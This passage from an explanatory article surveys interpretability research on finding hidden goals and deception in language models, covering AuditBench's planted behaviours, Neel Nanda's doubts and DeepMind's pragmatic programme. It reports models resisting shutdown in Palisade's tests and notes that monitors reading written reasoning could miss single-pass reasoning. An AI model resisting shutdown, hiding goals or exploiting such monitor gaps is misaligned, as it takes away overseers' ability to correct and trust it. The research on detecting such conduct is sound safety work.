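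The target goes well beyond anything Anthropic claimed for SAEs in 2024. Meeting it requires a method that reliably finds most faults, including ones nobody planted. The month before, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had told VentureBeat that finding models' hidden goals "very much remains an open problem".

The results published in 2026 were still well short of the target. On the most difficult models in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found the hidden behaviour in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Stronger investigators might do better, but real faults might be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a fault can leave unusually clear traces inside a model.

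### Why Nanda gave up on guarantees

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, and that nothing else would either. He told Wiblin that people sometimes assume a model becomes trustworthy once someone interprets it. An incomplete interpretation does not justify that trust, because researchers who understood 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%. A new model might also deceive people in a way that looked different from anything researchers had studied.

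He had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now thought this vision was "probably dead", because models had turned out to be too messy and competition would push companies to deploy very capable systems before researchers could finish. He still thought that detecting deception with medium reliability would be very valuable as one of several imperfect safeguards.

His team's disappointing results with SAEs also changed how Nanda thought research should be done. He said the team learned little in the first half of 2024, while it was improving scores for reconstruction and interpretability, and learned more once it tested what SAEs could do.

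### The pragmatic programme and its critics

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would work on problems that seemed important for making advanced AI safe, and measure progress on tasks it could test with current models. It recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only after these had failed.

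A case from earlier that year shows the appeal of this approach. Palisade Research had reported that some models resisted being shut down while solving maths problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown was more important, they stopped resisting. The team did not need an SAE, although one might have found a feature for survival.

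The policy could exclude the most valuable research if that research takes too long to show results. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had had to try. Nanda's team does allow research driven by curiosity, but aims to check after two weeks whether it can show a result on a measurable task.

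Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the GPT-4 study, also defended the ambitious aim that December. He thought the field was still progressing towards full understanding, and pointed to his group's work on small language models in which most of the weights are zero. These models have so few connections that people can follow some of their computations from start to finish without first decomposing the model with an SAE. But they take far more compute to train than ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody can yet build a competitive chatbot this way.

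In 2026, *The pragmatic interpretability trap* and critics in the discussion around it objected to judging interpretability by whether it beats simpler methods. They argued that looking inside a model takes substantial resources, yet methods that do so have to compete with prompting, which doesn't require it. Under this standard, research that improves a score will survive even if it explains nothing, and explanatory research may be lost. One of their examples was the NLA, whose descriptions may be false and can't be traced to particular parts of the activations.

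This is a reasonable complaint about NLAs as explanations, but less so about their use in audits. The description that suggested Opus 4.6 took its users for Russian speakers was useful because the team could check the training data and find the fault without having to trust the description. A guarantee that a model had no hidden goals would be different. With no faulty example to find, the auditors would have to trust the tool when it found nothing.

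Nanda was more hopeful about reading models in his July 2026 review than in his interview a year earlier. He wrote that Anthropic's paper provided strong evidence that models keep a kind of working memory, and that it was a promising start at reading that memory. He expected this to become more important because larger models can do more reasoning in a single pass without writing it down, and monitors that rely on written reasoning would miss it. But the lens mostly shows which concepts a model is using, and shows very little about how the model computes them.
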